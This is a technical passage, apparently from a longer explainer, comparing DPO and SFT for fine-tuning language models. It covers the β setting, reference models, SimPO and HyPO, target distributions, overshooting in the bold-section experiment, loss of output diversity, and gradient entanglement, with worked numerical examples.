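Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, as the arithmetic predicts. Quality rose at first, then dropped, and for Tulu 2 it collapsed. A developer who chose β by ranking accuracy would have picked the worst setting for both models. The best value for quality was well below the common default of 0.1, but not far above the values that harmed quality.

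The best β also depends on the preference pairs in the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from an earlier study, β-DPO, which separated pairs of similar quality from pairs with a large difference in quality. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 33 per cent after training on the similar pairs and rose from 7 to 31 per cent after training on the very different ones. Plausibly, a small β lets these easier pairs keep changing the model long after it has learned what it can from them.

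### Completions that are in no pair

In the RLHF objective, β sets how strongly a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, and that penalty averages over everything the policy might generate. The DPO loss includes only the two completions in each pair, so it doesn't directly penalise changes to any other completion.

The four completions A, B, C and D show how much freedom this leaves when the only pair in the data prefers A to B. Here are two policies that DPO cannot tell apart:

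| | A | B | C | D | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Policy 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.05 |

Both policies make A twice as probable as B, so they have the same margin, weight and loss at every β. The RLHF penalty would be about fifteen times larger for the second policy, which nearly always gives an answer that no judge has seen.

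The derivation of DPO is still valid, because it describes the ideal policy, for which every gap between completions has the right size. Determining all those gaps requires comparisons that link every completion to every other, directly or through a chain. Yang and colleagues state a condition of this kind when they extend a result about pairs to the whole policy. A real dataset contains very few of the enormous number of possible completions for each prompt. For the rest, the policy stays near the reference model only because it started there and training took a limited number of small steps.

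The reference model doesn't prevent extreme changes within the completions in the data either. Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. Among frequent tokens, the marker that ends an answer lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers. A smaller β made the drop larger. The DPO loss depends on the total change in log probability over a completion, so a very large change at one token can be obscured by small changes at hundreds of others.

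### Using another reference model, or none

The loss does not require the reference model to be the policy's starting point. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives each policy's score at its best β.

| Policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
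|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each policy did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2), even when another reference was more capable. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy and reference need to be similar, but four combinations are too few to establish this.

With a different reference model, the margins also no longer start at zero, because the policy and the reference initially assign different relative probabilities to the winner and loser. A pair gets a large weight if the winner's probability relative to the loser's is lower under the policy than under the reference, so training pulls the policy towards the stronger model's relative probabilities for each pair. This may be why the Mistral policy ended with a score so close to its reference model's. The best β in both successful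 cases was 1, a hundred times the best value when the Mistral policy was its own reference, which fits this explanation.

The reference model can be removed by using β log π(y | x) as the reward in the loss. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the Mistral model, it scored worse than with DPO, at 12.84 compared with 16.25, even though its ranking accuracy was higher, at 69.7 per cent compared with 60.5. Its answers were also twice as long.

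SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, is the best-known method without a reference model, and it makes two other changes to compensate. Fan and colleagues give its loss as

L_SimPO = − average of log σ( (β/|winner|) log π(winner | x) − (β/|loser|) log π(loser | x) − γ )

where |winner| and |loser| are the lengths in tokens and γ is a lead that the winner must reach. Suppose that the winner in the first example has 120 tokens and the loser 80. The policy's average log-probability per token is then −0.983 for the winner and −1.038 for the loser, so by SimPO's measure the winner is already slightly ahead. With β = 10 and γ = 3, the weight is still 0.92, because the lead is far smaller than γ requires. Dividing by length also changes the direction of a pair's update, which a reference model never does, since it scales the winner's part and the loser's part by different amounts.

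SimPO's measured advantage over DPO varies between studies. Yuan and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO scored 46.0 and DPO 40.9. Yang and colleagues started from the same model and found 25.9 for SimPO and 25.1 for DPO after adjusting for length, with DPO slightly ahead before the adjustment. Each group was promoting its own method, so neither had an obvious reason to favour SimPO or DPO. DPO's score differs by almost 16 points between the two papers, far more than the two methods differ within either, so details of the training data and set-up evidently matter a great deal.

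Tuning β also matters. ORPO, another method without a reference model, had outperformed a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues found that DPO at β = 0.01 beat ORPO's score of 14.7.

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called HyPO, which uses the reference model only for pairs that it ranks correctly. If the reference model's gap is negative, HyPO replaces it with zero. In the first example, −40 becomes 0, the margin becomes −3.5 and the weight returns to 0.97. This correction would still be needed with a better reference model, because even a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO gave the losing response more probability in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

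The cleanest test of HyPO against DPO used the same SFT model, training pairs and settings for both. Ranking accuracy was 55.9 per cent for DPO and 60.4 per cent for HyPO, and GPT-4 preferred HyPO's answers 55.9 per cent of the time (the repeated figure is a coincidence). The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, comes from a version with two further changes, a stronger reference model and an extra lead that the winner must reach. On the Llama 3 models, HyPO beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points with these changes and 4.7 points without them, so replacing the negative gaps accounts for roughly half of the gain.

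HyPO has a drawback, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability because the pair is mislabelled. DPO's training signal on such a pair weakens once the policy has moved a little towards the label, whereas HyPO keeps training the policy towards the wrong response.

### Why SFT has no such anchor

One could also measure demonstrations against a reference model by replacing log π(y | x) in the SFT loss with log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). This would subtract a constant from each demonstration's log-probability, which would change the value of the loss but not its gradients.

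The reference model affects DPO's gradient because the slope of the logistic loss depends on the margin, which is measured relative to the reference model. The SFT loss is linear in the log-probability, so its slope is the same everywhere, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability would not change the gradient. Unless the developer adds a separate penalty, an SFT model stays near its starting point only because training takes a limited number of small steps.

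Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach the same conclusion by a longer route and make a stronger claim, that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward. They start from an objective that imitates the demonstrators' distribution q while staying close to the reference model:

minimise D(π, q) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

D can be any f-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the KL divergence. The derivation is easiest to follow if each completion counts as a single choice:

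1. A standard identity rewrites D as a maximum over functions r, which play the part of rewards. The identity uses f*, the convex conjugate of the function f that defines the divergence.
2. Exchanging the order of the minimum and the maximum leaves the RLHF objective as an inner problem. Its known solution makes r equal to the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt.
3. For D they choose the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They take its conjugate to be f*(t) = t.
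4. The constants cancel, and what remains is to maximise the average over demonstrations of β log π(y | x) − β log π_ref(y | x). The second term has no gradient, so this is SFT.

The third step fails. For total variation, f(u) = ½|u − 1|, and f*(t) is the largest value of tu − ½|u − 1| over u ≥ 0. f*(t) equals t only when t is between −½ and ½. Above ½ it is infinite, and below −½ it stays at −½. Since t is minus the reward, no reward may be lower than −½, and any reward above ½ counts as ½. The proof in the paper's appendix includes this restriction through the exchange in step 2 but omits it in the next line.

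The restriction changes which policy is optimal. Suppose that every demonstrator writes A, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.20, and β is 1. The total variation distance is then 1 − π(A), and the policy that minimises the original objective gives A a probability of 0.405. Because the bounds allow rewards to differ by at most 1, the odds of A can grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. SFT has no such limit, so it pushes A's probability towards 1.

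When β is 0.01, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, and the two answers are almost the same. But we can learn little about SFT from that agreement, because every f-divergence is smallest when the policy matches the demonstrators.

A weaker version of the claim is true. SFT does produce an implicit reward, but so does any other way of changing the model's weights. The formula for the RLHF optimum implies that any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives every completion a nonzero probability.

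Wang and colleagues infer that SFT should take smaller steps to make up for having no reference model. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on demonstrations and then with DPO, cutting the usual SFT learning rate by a factor of 4 for Llama and 20 for Mistral. After DPO, the lower rate raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent, a relative gain of 38 per cent (they report up to 25), and Llama's from 17.3 to 19.4. After SFT alone, Mistral improved only from 5.7 to 6.7.

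The result is useful, but it isn't evidence for the derivation, because smaller steps would also help if ordinary SFT were overwriting abilities from pretraining. The comparison also has a weakness, since Wang and colleagues trained the new models themselves but used baselines released by SimPO's developers. The gain wasn't universal either. When SimPO replaced DPO as the second stage, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 22.6 to 14.9 per cent.

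They also tested SFT losses that are derived from other divergences and do keep the reference model. The loss based on the Pearson χ² divergence includes the square of the log-probability difference between the policy and the reference model, so its slope changes as the policy moves, much as DPO's does. Before DPO, it gave slightly worse models than ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate, but after DPO its models were slightly better, at 20.1 against 19.4 per cent for Llama and 23.1 against 21.5 per cent for Mistral.

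## Imitating the winner or moving away from the loser

SFT can train on only the chosen completions of a preference dataset, while DPO trains on the full pairs. SFT then treats the chosen completions as demonstrations, so its target is π_w, the distribution of chosen completions to a prompt. DPO's target distribution depends on π_w, the distribution of rejected completions π_l, and the reference model.

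### The target of each loss

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive DPO's target under the assumption that the winner and loser in each pair are independent draws from π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need dividing by their total. They prove this with a functional derivative. A shorter proof takes two completions, a and b, at a time:

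1. By independence, a beats b in a share π_w(a)π_l(b) of all pairs, and b beats a in a share π_w(b)π_l(a).
2. If m is the margin of a over b, these pairs add −π_w(a)π_l(b) log σ(m) − π_w(b)π_l(a) log σ(−m) to the loss. The sum is smallest when σ(m) equals the fraction of these contests that a wins, which means m = log(π_w(a)/π_l(a)) − log(π_w(b)/π_l(b)).
3. If every completion y has an implicit reward of log(π_w(y)/π_l(y)) plus a constant, every pair has its ideal margin at once, so no policy can do better.
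4. Setting β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equal to this reward and solving for π(y) gives the formula.

The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers judges whose preferences can't be described by any set of scores. Like the result for SFT, it assumes unlimited data and a fully flexible policy. It also requires every completion to occur among both winners and losers.

Independence is a strong assumption, because in real datasets the winning and losing completions usually come from the same comparison. Suppose a dataset compares only two completions, and judges prefer the first 90 per cent of the time. The first then makes up 90 per cent of winners and 10 per cent of losers, so the formula multiplies its odds by 81^(1/β). The correct factor is 9^(1/β), because the first completion is compared only with the second. In this case, the formula gives the right direction of change but overestimates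 its size.

For an example that satisfies the assumption, suppose a model can answer a prompt with a paragraph, a list or a table, where each format counts as a single completion and the losers are sampled from the reference model.

| | Paragraph | List | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and losers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Winners | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Target of SFT | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
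| Target of DPO, β = 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Target of DPO, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Target of DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Target of DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The ratio of winners to losers is 0.8 for paragraphs, 1.33 for lists and 1 for tables. At β = 0.1 the formula raises these ratios to the tenth power, which gives 0.107, 17.8 and 1. Multiplying each result by its reference probability and dividing by the sum of the products, 5.58, gives the last row.

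In this dataset, lists win 62.5 per cent of their comparisons with paragraphs. SFT on the winners produces a model that writes lists in 40 per cent of its answers. With the same modest preference for lists, DPO at its common default setting produces a model that writes almost only lists. This requires the gap between the log-probabilities of a list and a paragraph to grow by 5.1. Training can easily produce that much growth, since the gap between winners and losers grew by 14.45 in the Pythia-410M run described earlier.

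Pan and colleagues also show that DPO's target minimises

KL(π ‖ π_w) − KL(π ‖ π_l) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The three terms pull the policy towards the winners, away from the losers and back to the reference model. In the example, the losers come from the reference model, so the last two terms combine into −(1 − β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref). At β = 1 they cancel and only the pull towards the winners remains, so DPO and SFT agree. At β = 0.1 the push away from the losers is ten times as strong as the pull back to the reference model, and the policy does better on this objective by moving further from the reference model than the winners' distribution is.

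### Three bold sections, then eighty-one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether DPO can take a model beyond its examples by training it on bold sections, which are easy to count. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response." Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote training answers with an exact number of bold sections, and a program checked the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

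| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three bold sections lowered the average, because the model already wrote about six. DPO with the same kind of answer as the winner and a two-section answer as the loser raised the average almost fourteenfold. The last two rows are controls. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated bold sections, and training on pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing, so the effect came from the difference between winner and loser, not from DPO training in general.

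A simplified policy with one adjustable number shows why. Let k(y) be the number of bold sections in a completion, and suppose training can only change λ in

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ k(y))

At λ = 0 the policy equals the reference model, and a larger λ favours answers with more bold sections. Differentiating the two losses gives these pushes on λ:

- SFT: k(demonstration) − the policy's average k
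- DPO: β × σ(−margin) × ( k(winner) − k(loser) )

The SFT gradient is zero once the policy's average number of sections matches the average in the demonstrations. In the DPO gradient, the policy's average cancels out, so a pair whose winner has one more section than its loser pushes λ upwards whether the model currently writes two sections or eighty. The pair's weight shrinks as λ rises, which slows the increase but never stops it.

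This simple policy predicts the direction of all six results, but not all their sizes. SFT on nine-section answers should have stopped at nine but reached 24.6. Geng and colleagues do not explain this number. A minority of answers with bold type on nearly every word would be enough to produce it. Whatever the cause, SFT can also overshoot in practice.

In one sample from Geng and colleagues, the model answered a question about graph theory under five sensible headings before DPO training. Afterwards it put 89 separate pieces of text in bold, many of them single words such as "that" and "to". The training settings probably made this more extreme. They divided log-probabilities by answer length and tried β values of 5 and 10. For a 300-token answer, a β of 5 here corresponds to about 0.017 in ordinary DPO, which is low. They also chose the settings that did best on validation data, which would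 have favoured excessive bolding if "best" meant the most bold sections.

DPO can therefore take a model past its examples, which is useful when the difference between winners and losers is the quality a developer wants more of. The drawback is that the pairs only give a direction, without a stopping point. No pair in this experiment showed that six headings are helpful and eighty are absurd, and a developer who wanted that limit would have to include pairs in which the answer with fewer headings wins.

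The result also limits a theorem by Pan and colleagues that a DPO step does not change the probability of a completion absent from the data. They infer that DPO cannot promote good behaviour that the pairs do not cover. Their proof assumes that each completion's log-probability can move independently, which is not true in a real network. In the bold-section experiment, answers with dozens of sections became common even though no training answer had more than three.

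### Longer answers and less varied ones

The same two pushes apply to any countable feature of an answer, including those no judge was asked about. Suppose winners average 300 tokens, losers average 280 and the model's own answers average 400. SFT on the winners makes the model's answers shorter, and DPO makes them longer.

Geng and colleagues found an effect of this kind while checking their labels. In their original pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote every winner and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote every loser. GPT-4o relabelled the pairs and agreed with 80.5 per cent of the original labels. After DPO on GPT-4o's labels, the model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 instructions were around 200 characters longer than after DPO on the original labels. Geng and colleagues think this is probably because language-model judges favour longer answers. The texts in both datasets were the same,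 so changing the labels on about a fifth of the pairs was enough to make the answers longer. Both models were trained with DPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much longer the answers would be than after SFT.

Exaggeration should also make answers less varied. The exponential of a distribution's entropy measures variety as an effective number of options. In the example with paragraphs, lists and tables, that number is 2.8 for the reference model, 2.9 for SFT's target and 1.2 for DPO's target at β = 0.1.

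Measurements on real models complicate this account. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that its developers released after each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using the distance between numerical representations of the texts. The table gives the changes as percentages of the untuned base model's diversity. The final stage is reinforcement learning (RL).

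| Line of models | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT accounts for the larger loss of diversity in both lines. This fits the theory that SFT on uniform demonstrations produces uniform answers. The Think line's roughly 2.3 million demonstrations came from just two models. The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, used demonstrations from a wider range of sources, and restored some of the diversity that the Think model had lost.

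DPO had less diversity left to remove in the Think line, and it removed a smaller share of what remained after SFT, about 11 per cent compared with 37 per cent in the Instruct line. On some tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. This happened in the Instruct line on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in the Think line on three mathematics and coding tasks. The formula allows this because DPO spreads probability out when rare answers are more common among winners than among losers.

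These figures don't establish which method narrows a model more, because the stages ran one after another on different data and the SFT datasets were around ten times as large as the DPO ones. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on story writing that found the steepest drop at DPO, and they argue that the composition of the data explains much of the disagreement.

Some of the drop in variety was an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of short programming problems. Varied wording can also hide a loss of variety in meaning. In creative writing, the final Think model's vocabulary was far more varied than the base model's, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell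 from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Losers from the current policy

DPO overshoots in these examples because the losers stay the same while the policy changes. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the winners are fixed but the policy being trained generates a new loser for each pair. The method treats the fixed winner as better without using a judge to compare the two answers.

In the model with one adjustable number, this makes DPO's push almost the same as SFT's. The average k(loser) is now the policy's own average, so the average of k(winner) − k(loser) equals the difference in the SFT formula. The push stops when the model writes as many bold sections as the winners contain.

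Pan and colleagues prove a general version for small β. When margins are small, the DPO weight σ(−margin) is close to 1/2 − margin/4. Under the constant weight of 1/2, the losers' part of the gradient averages to zero, because

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The winners' part remains, and it is the SFT gradient times β/2. The correction of −margin/4 contributes a KL penalty, and the result is

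∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) × ∇[ L_SFT + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The first term is better supported than the second. The correction also produces another term, which gives less weight to winners that the policy already favours more than the reference model does. Pan and colleagues treat this term as part of a small error, although it is of the same order in β as the penalty they keep. The approximation is also accurate only when margins are small, and a small β ensures this only while the policy is fairly close to the reference model. At a margin of 2, for example, the approximate weight is 0 and the true weight is 0.12.

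The formula for DPO's target gives an exact answer for a fully flexible policy. Training can only come to rest where the policy is the best response to its own samples as losers. Putting π in the place of π_l and solving gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_w(y | x)^(1/(1+β)) × π_ref(y | x)^(β/(1+β))

With β = 0.1 and the same three formats, the probabilities are 0.409 for a paragraph, 0.391 for a list and 0.200 for a table. Minimising the SFT loss plus the KL penalty gives 0.405, 0.395 and 0.200, so the penalty accounts for only about half of the shift towards the reference model. Both results are very close to SFT's 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and far from the 0.95 for lists that DPO reaches with fixed losers. Once lists are as common in the policy's outputs as they are among the winners, they appear equally often among winners and losers and have almost no advantage left.

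Pan and colleagues then compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT. They trained one copy with further SFT on the best available answer to each prompt, and the other with DPO at β = 0.1, using the same answers as winners and its own samples as losers. The scores are length-adjusted percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of prompts | Before | Further SFT | DPO with sampled losers |
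|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |

On four other benchmarks, the two methods were never more than a point apart. This similarity is weaker support for the theorem than Pan and colleagues take it to be, because models with similar scores can give quite different answers. Ordinary DPO with the same UltraFeedback winners and fixed losers of the lowest quality scored 36.5. This was closer to SFT's score than DPO with sampled losers came, even though the theorem does not cover this setup. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that the trained models give to the same completions.

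### What two weak teachers can show

Most of what developers want from a model is harder to count than bold sections. Geng and colleagues propose that the same effect works for general quality, so a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak model's answers over an even weaker model's. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier.

Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. The direction θ*, perpendicular to the boundary, describes the true rule, and each classifier has its own direction. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ*. Accuracy is 100 per cent at 0 degrees, 80 per cent at 36 degrees and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, at 90 degrees.

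Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every input, and θ_c is the more accurate. Training raises the log-probability that a student gives to θ_c's label and lowers the log-probability of θ_r's label. This is the difference at the heart of DPO, without the weight or the reference model. When the teachers agree on an input, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the step is proportional to

θ_c / |θ_c| − θ_r / |θ_r|

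The component of this step along θ* is the cosine of the angle between θ_c and θ* minus the cosine of the angle between θ_r and θ*. It is positive whenever teacher θ_c is more accurate than teacher θ_r, even if both are poor.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the student is 36 degrees from the truth θ*, and the teachers θ_c and θ_r are 54 and 72 degrees away on the same side. Their accuracies are 80, 70 and 60 per cent respectively. SFT on θ_c's labels turns the student towards 54 degrees, so it gets worse from the first step. The difference between the teachers, θ_c − θ_r, points 27 degrees to the other side of θ*. Following it at first improves the student, even though both teachers are less accurate than it is. The student reaches perfect accuracy at θ*, but further training turns it past θ* towards an accuracy of 85 per cent.

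In general, the teachers' errors point in many directions, and the difference between them can reinforce an error that the student already has. Geng and colleagues prove that a suitable amount of training improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles for the two teachers and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually tiny. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least nine in ten random pairs of teachers meet the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The amount of training still matters, because the teachers' own errors build up in the student if it continues for too long.

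The theorem shows that the difference between two weak teachers can help, but not that SFT on the better teacher would hurt. When the errors are unrelated, the same calculation implies that the first SFT steps on θ_c's labels also improve the student, as long as θ_c is better than guessing. The student gets worse only later, as it becomes a copy of its teacher. Using the difference has a clear advantage when the student and both teachers share the same errors, as in the two-dimensional example. Language models that learned from much the same web text probably share many errors, but the proof doesn't assume this.

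## Why SFT can raise the loser and DPO can lower the winner

In a real network, the probabilities of all answers depend on the same weights, so a training step on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. This is why SFT on the winners can also make the losers more probable, and why DPO can make the winners less probable even while its loss falls.

### One overlap term

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities. Each is a list with one number per weight and gives the direction in which that log-probability rises fastest. For a small step, an answer's log-probability changes by the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights, which is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. SFT on the winner moves the weights along g_w, and DPO moves them along g_w − g_l. Up to a positive factor, the log-probabilities then change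 as follows, where ‖g‖² is the dot product of g with itself.

| | Change in the winner | Change in the loser |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the winner | ‖g_w‖² | g_w·g_l |
| DPO | ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l | g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² |

The overlap g_w·g_l is positive when weight changes that raise the winner's log-probability also tend to raise the loser's. Any positive overlap makes SFT raise the loser, but DPO lowers the winner only if the overlap exceeds ‖g_w‖². As the table shows, this happens exactly when SFT on the winner would raise the loser's log-probability by more than the winner's.

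In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived the condition for DPO and named the effect gradient entanglement. The gap between winner and loser changes by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so a small step never narrows it. Either the winner rises while the loser falls, both fall with the loser falling further, or both rise with the winner rising further. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall. They also found that the loser's gradient is often longer than the winner's. When it is, both can fall but both cannot rise.

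### The four completions with shared features

Suppose A, B, C and D are replies to the professor who asked about a late assignment. The model uses two features of each reply: how far it deals with the assignment and how apologetic it is. C apologises at length without mentioning the assignment, and D neither apologises nor mentions it. A reply's logit is now the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, plus a fixed offset. Both weights start at zero, and the offsets give the same starting probabilities as before. Training can change only the two weights, so it can't change one reply's logit alone.

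| Completion | Assignment | Apology | Before | After an SFT step on A | After a DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.077 |
| B (loser) | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.619 | 0.057 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.069 | 0.852 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is its features minus the policy's average features, which are 1.2 for the assignment and 1.1 for apology. The gradient is therefore (0.8, −0.1) for A and (0.8, −1.1) for B. Their overlap is 0.64 + 0.11 = 0.75, compared with −0.30 with independent logits. ‖g_w‖² is 0.65 and ‖g_l‖² is 1.85.

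The SFT step, of size 1, adds A's gradient to the weights. This raises A's logit by 1.5 and B's by 1.6, because A differs from the average answer mainly in dealing with the assignment, and B does that just as well.

The DPO step has a total push of 1 and adds the difference between the two gradients, which is (0, 1). The feature that A and B share cancels, leaving only the apology feature. A's logit rises by 1 and C's by 3. A goes from half as probable as B to 1.36 times as probable, so the loss falls as intended, but A loses more than 60 per cent of its probability.

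A's probability falls because the average answer was already slightly more apologetic than A, at 1.1 compared with 1. A push of 0.01 would lower A's log-probability by only about 0.001, but the fall speeds up as C gains probability and makes the average answer more apologetic. At a total push of 4, A would be 27 times as probable as B, but its probability would be only 0.0002.

The same thing probably happened in the bold-section experiment. Its DPO winners had three bold sections, but the trained model's answers averaged 81, so training must have moved most of the model's probability away from answers like the winners.

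### Losers that rise during SFT

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the winners in Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of winners and losers rose together, and some losers even became more probable than the winners. They attribute this to the SFT loss having no penalty for rejected answers. The missing penalty explains why nothing in the loss stops the rise, but not what causes it. With independent logits, the loser falls even though SFT still has no such penalty. The rise needs a positive overlap, which is plausible for two replies in the same conversational style.

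Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the rise can be temporary. They trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples for several epochs, or passes through the data. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of answers to 500 of the prompts. The log-probabilities of losers and rephrased winners rose slightly at first and then fell. Those of winners with their words in random order fell from the start, so the early rise seems to depend on resemblance to the training answers.

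The same thing happens in the example with shared features, where a second SFT step raises A's probability from 0.280 to 0.353 but lowers B's from 0.619 to 0.468. After the first step, A and B together hold 90 per cent of the probability, so dealing with the assignment no longer distinguishes A from the average answer. The apology feature, on which A and B differ, now matters more, and the overlap has dropped from 0.75 to −0.21. Early in SFT, a model learns features that winners and losers share, so the probability of both rises. After that, further training on the winners can lower the probability of the losers.

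Ren and Sutherland also found that winners from other prompts in the training set kept becoming more probable as answers to the wrong prompt. They suggest that this is why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another, though they did not trace individual hallucinations to this cause. They also found that training on one answer written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of others, even when their meanings were very different. The overlap therefore depends on style as well as content.

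### Shared wording and falling winners

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of shared wording by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of short statements. They used DPO with the correct label as the winner and the opposite label as the loser, and varied only the words around the label.

| Winner for a positive statement | Loser | Winner's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
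| Positive. | Negative. | rose |
| Positive sentiment. | Negative sentiment. | fell |
| Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Negative sentiment based on my judgement. | fell further |

DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", but the network treats these two contexts as nearly the same. Suppose the policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". The push on a token's own logit is one minus its probability, so the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If the two contexts share that logit, it falls because the downward push is larger.

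Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that the shared tokens after the differing word become less likely in the winner if the policy is more confident of them in the winner than in the loser. The proof gives the direction of the effect but not a realistic size. In the example, each shared token lowers the winner's log-probability by at most 0.02, while the differing word raises it by about 1 if the two labels start out equally probable. It would take around fifty shared tokens to cancel that gain, but in the experiment one shared word was enough.

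Other experiments show that the winner's probability may rise before it falls. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. The winners gained probability early on, then lost it, while responses outside the preference data gained. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for the winner, while the loser's probability fell throughout.

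Yan and colleagues attribute the effect to a gradient that grows without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero. They differentiate the loss with respect to that probability, but training changes the model's weights. A small change in the weights alters a tiny probability only in proportion to that probability, which cancels the growth. The gradients of the two log-probabilities have coefficients of equal size throughout training, so the paper's explanation fails. The simulation still shows what can happen when answers share a network.

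*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a single training step on one preference pair. The winner's probability rose, the loser's fell and an unrelated answer's hardly changed, but answers similar in meaning to the winner also became more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may cause winners to fall. The test shows only that raising a winner can also raise similar answers. For the winner itself to fall, the downward push on the loser has to lower it more than its own upward push raises it.

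### The squeezing effect

The overlap determines whether the winner falls, but not which other answers gain. Part of the probability can go to whichever answer is already the most probable, through the squeezing effect described earlier. When logits are independent, one condition shows when this happens. After a small step that only lowers the loser's log-probability, another answer k gains if

π(k) + π(loser) > Σ π(y)²

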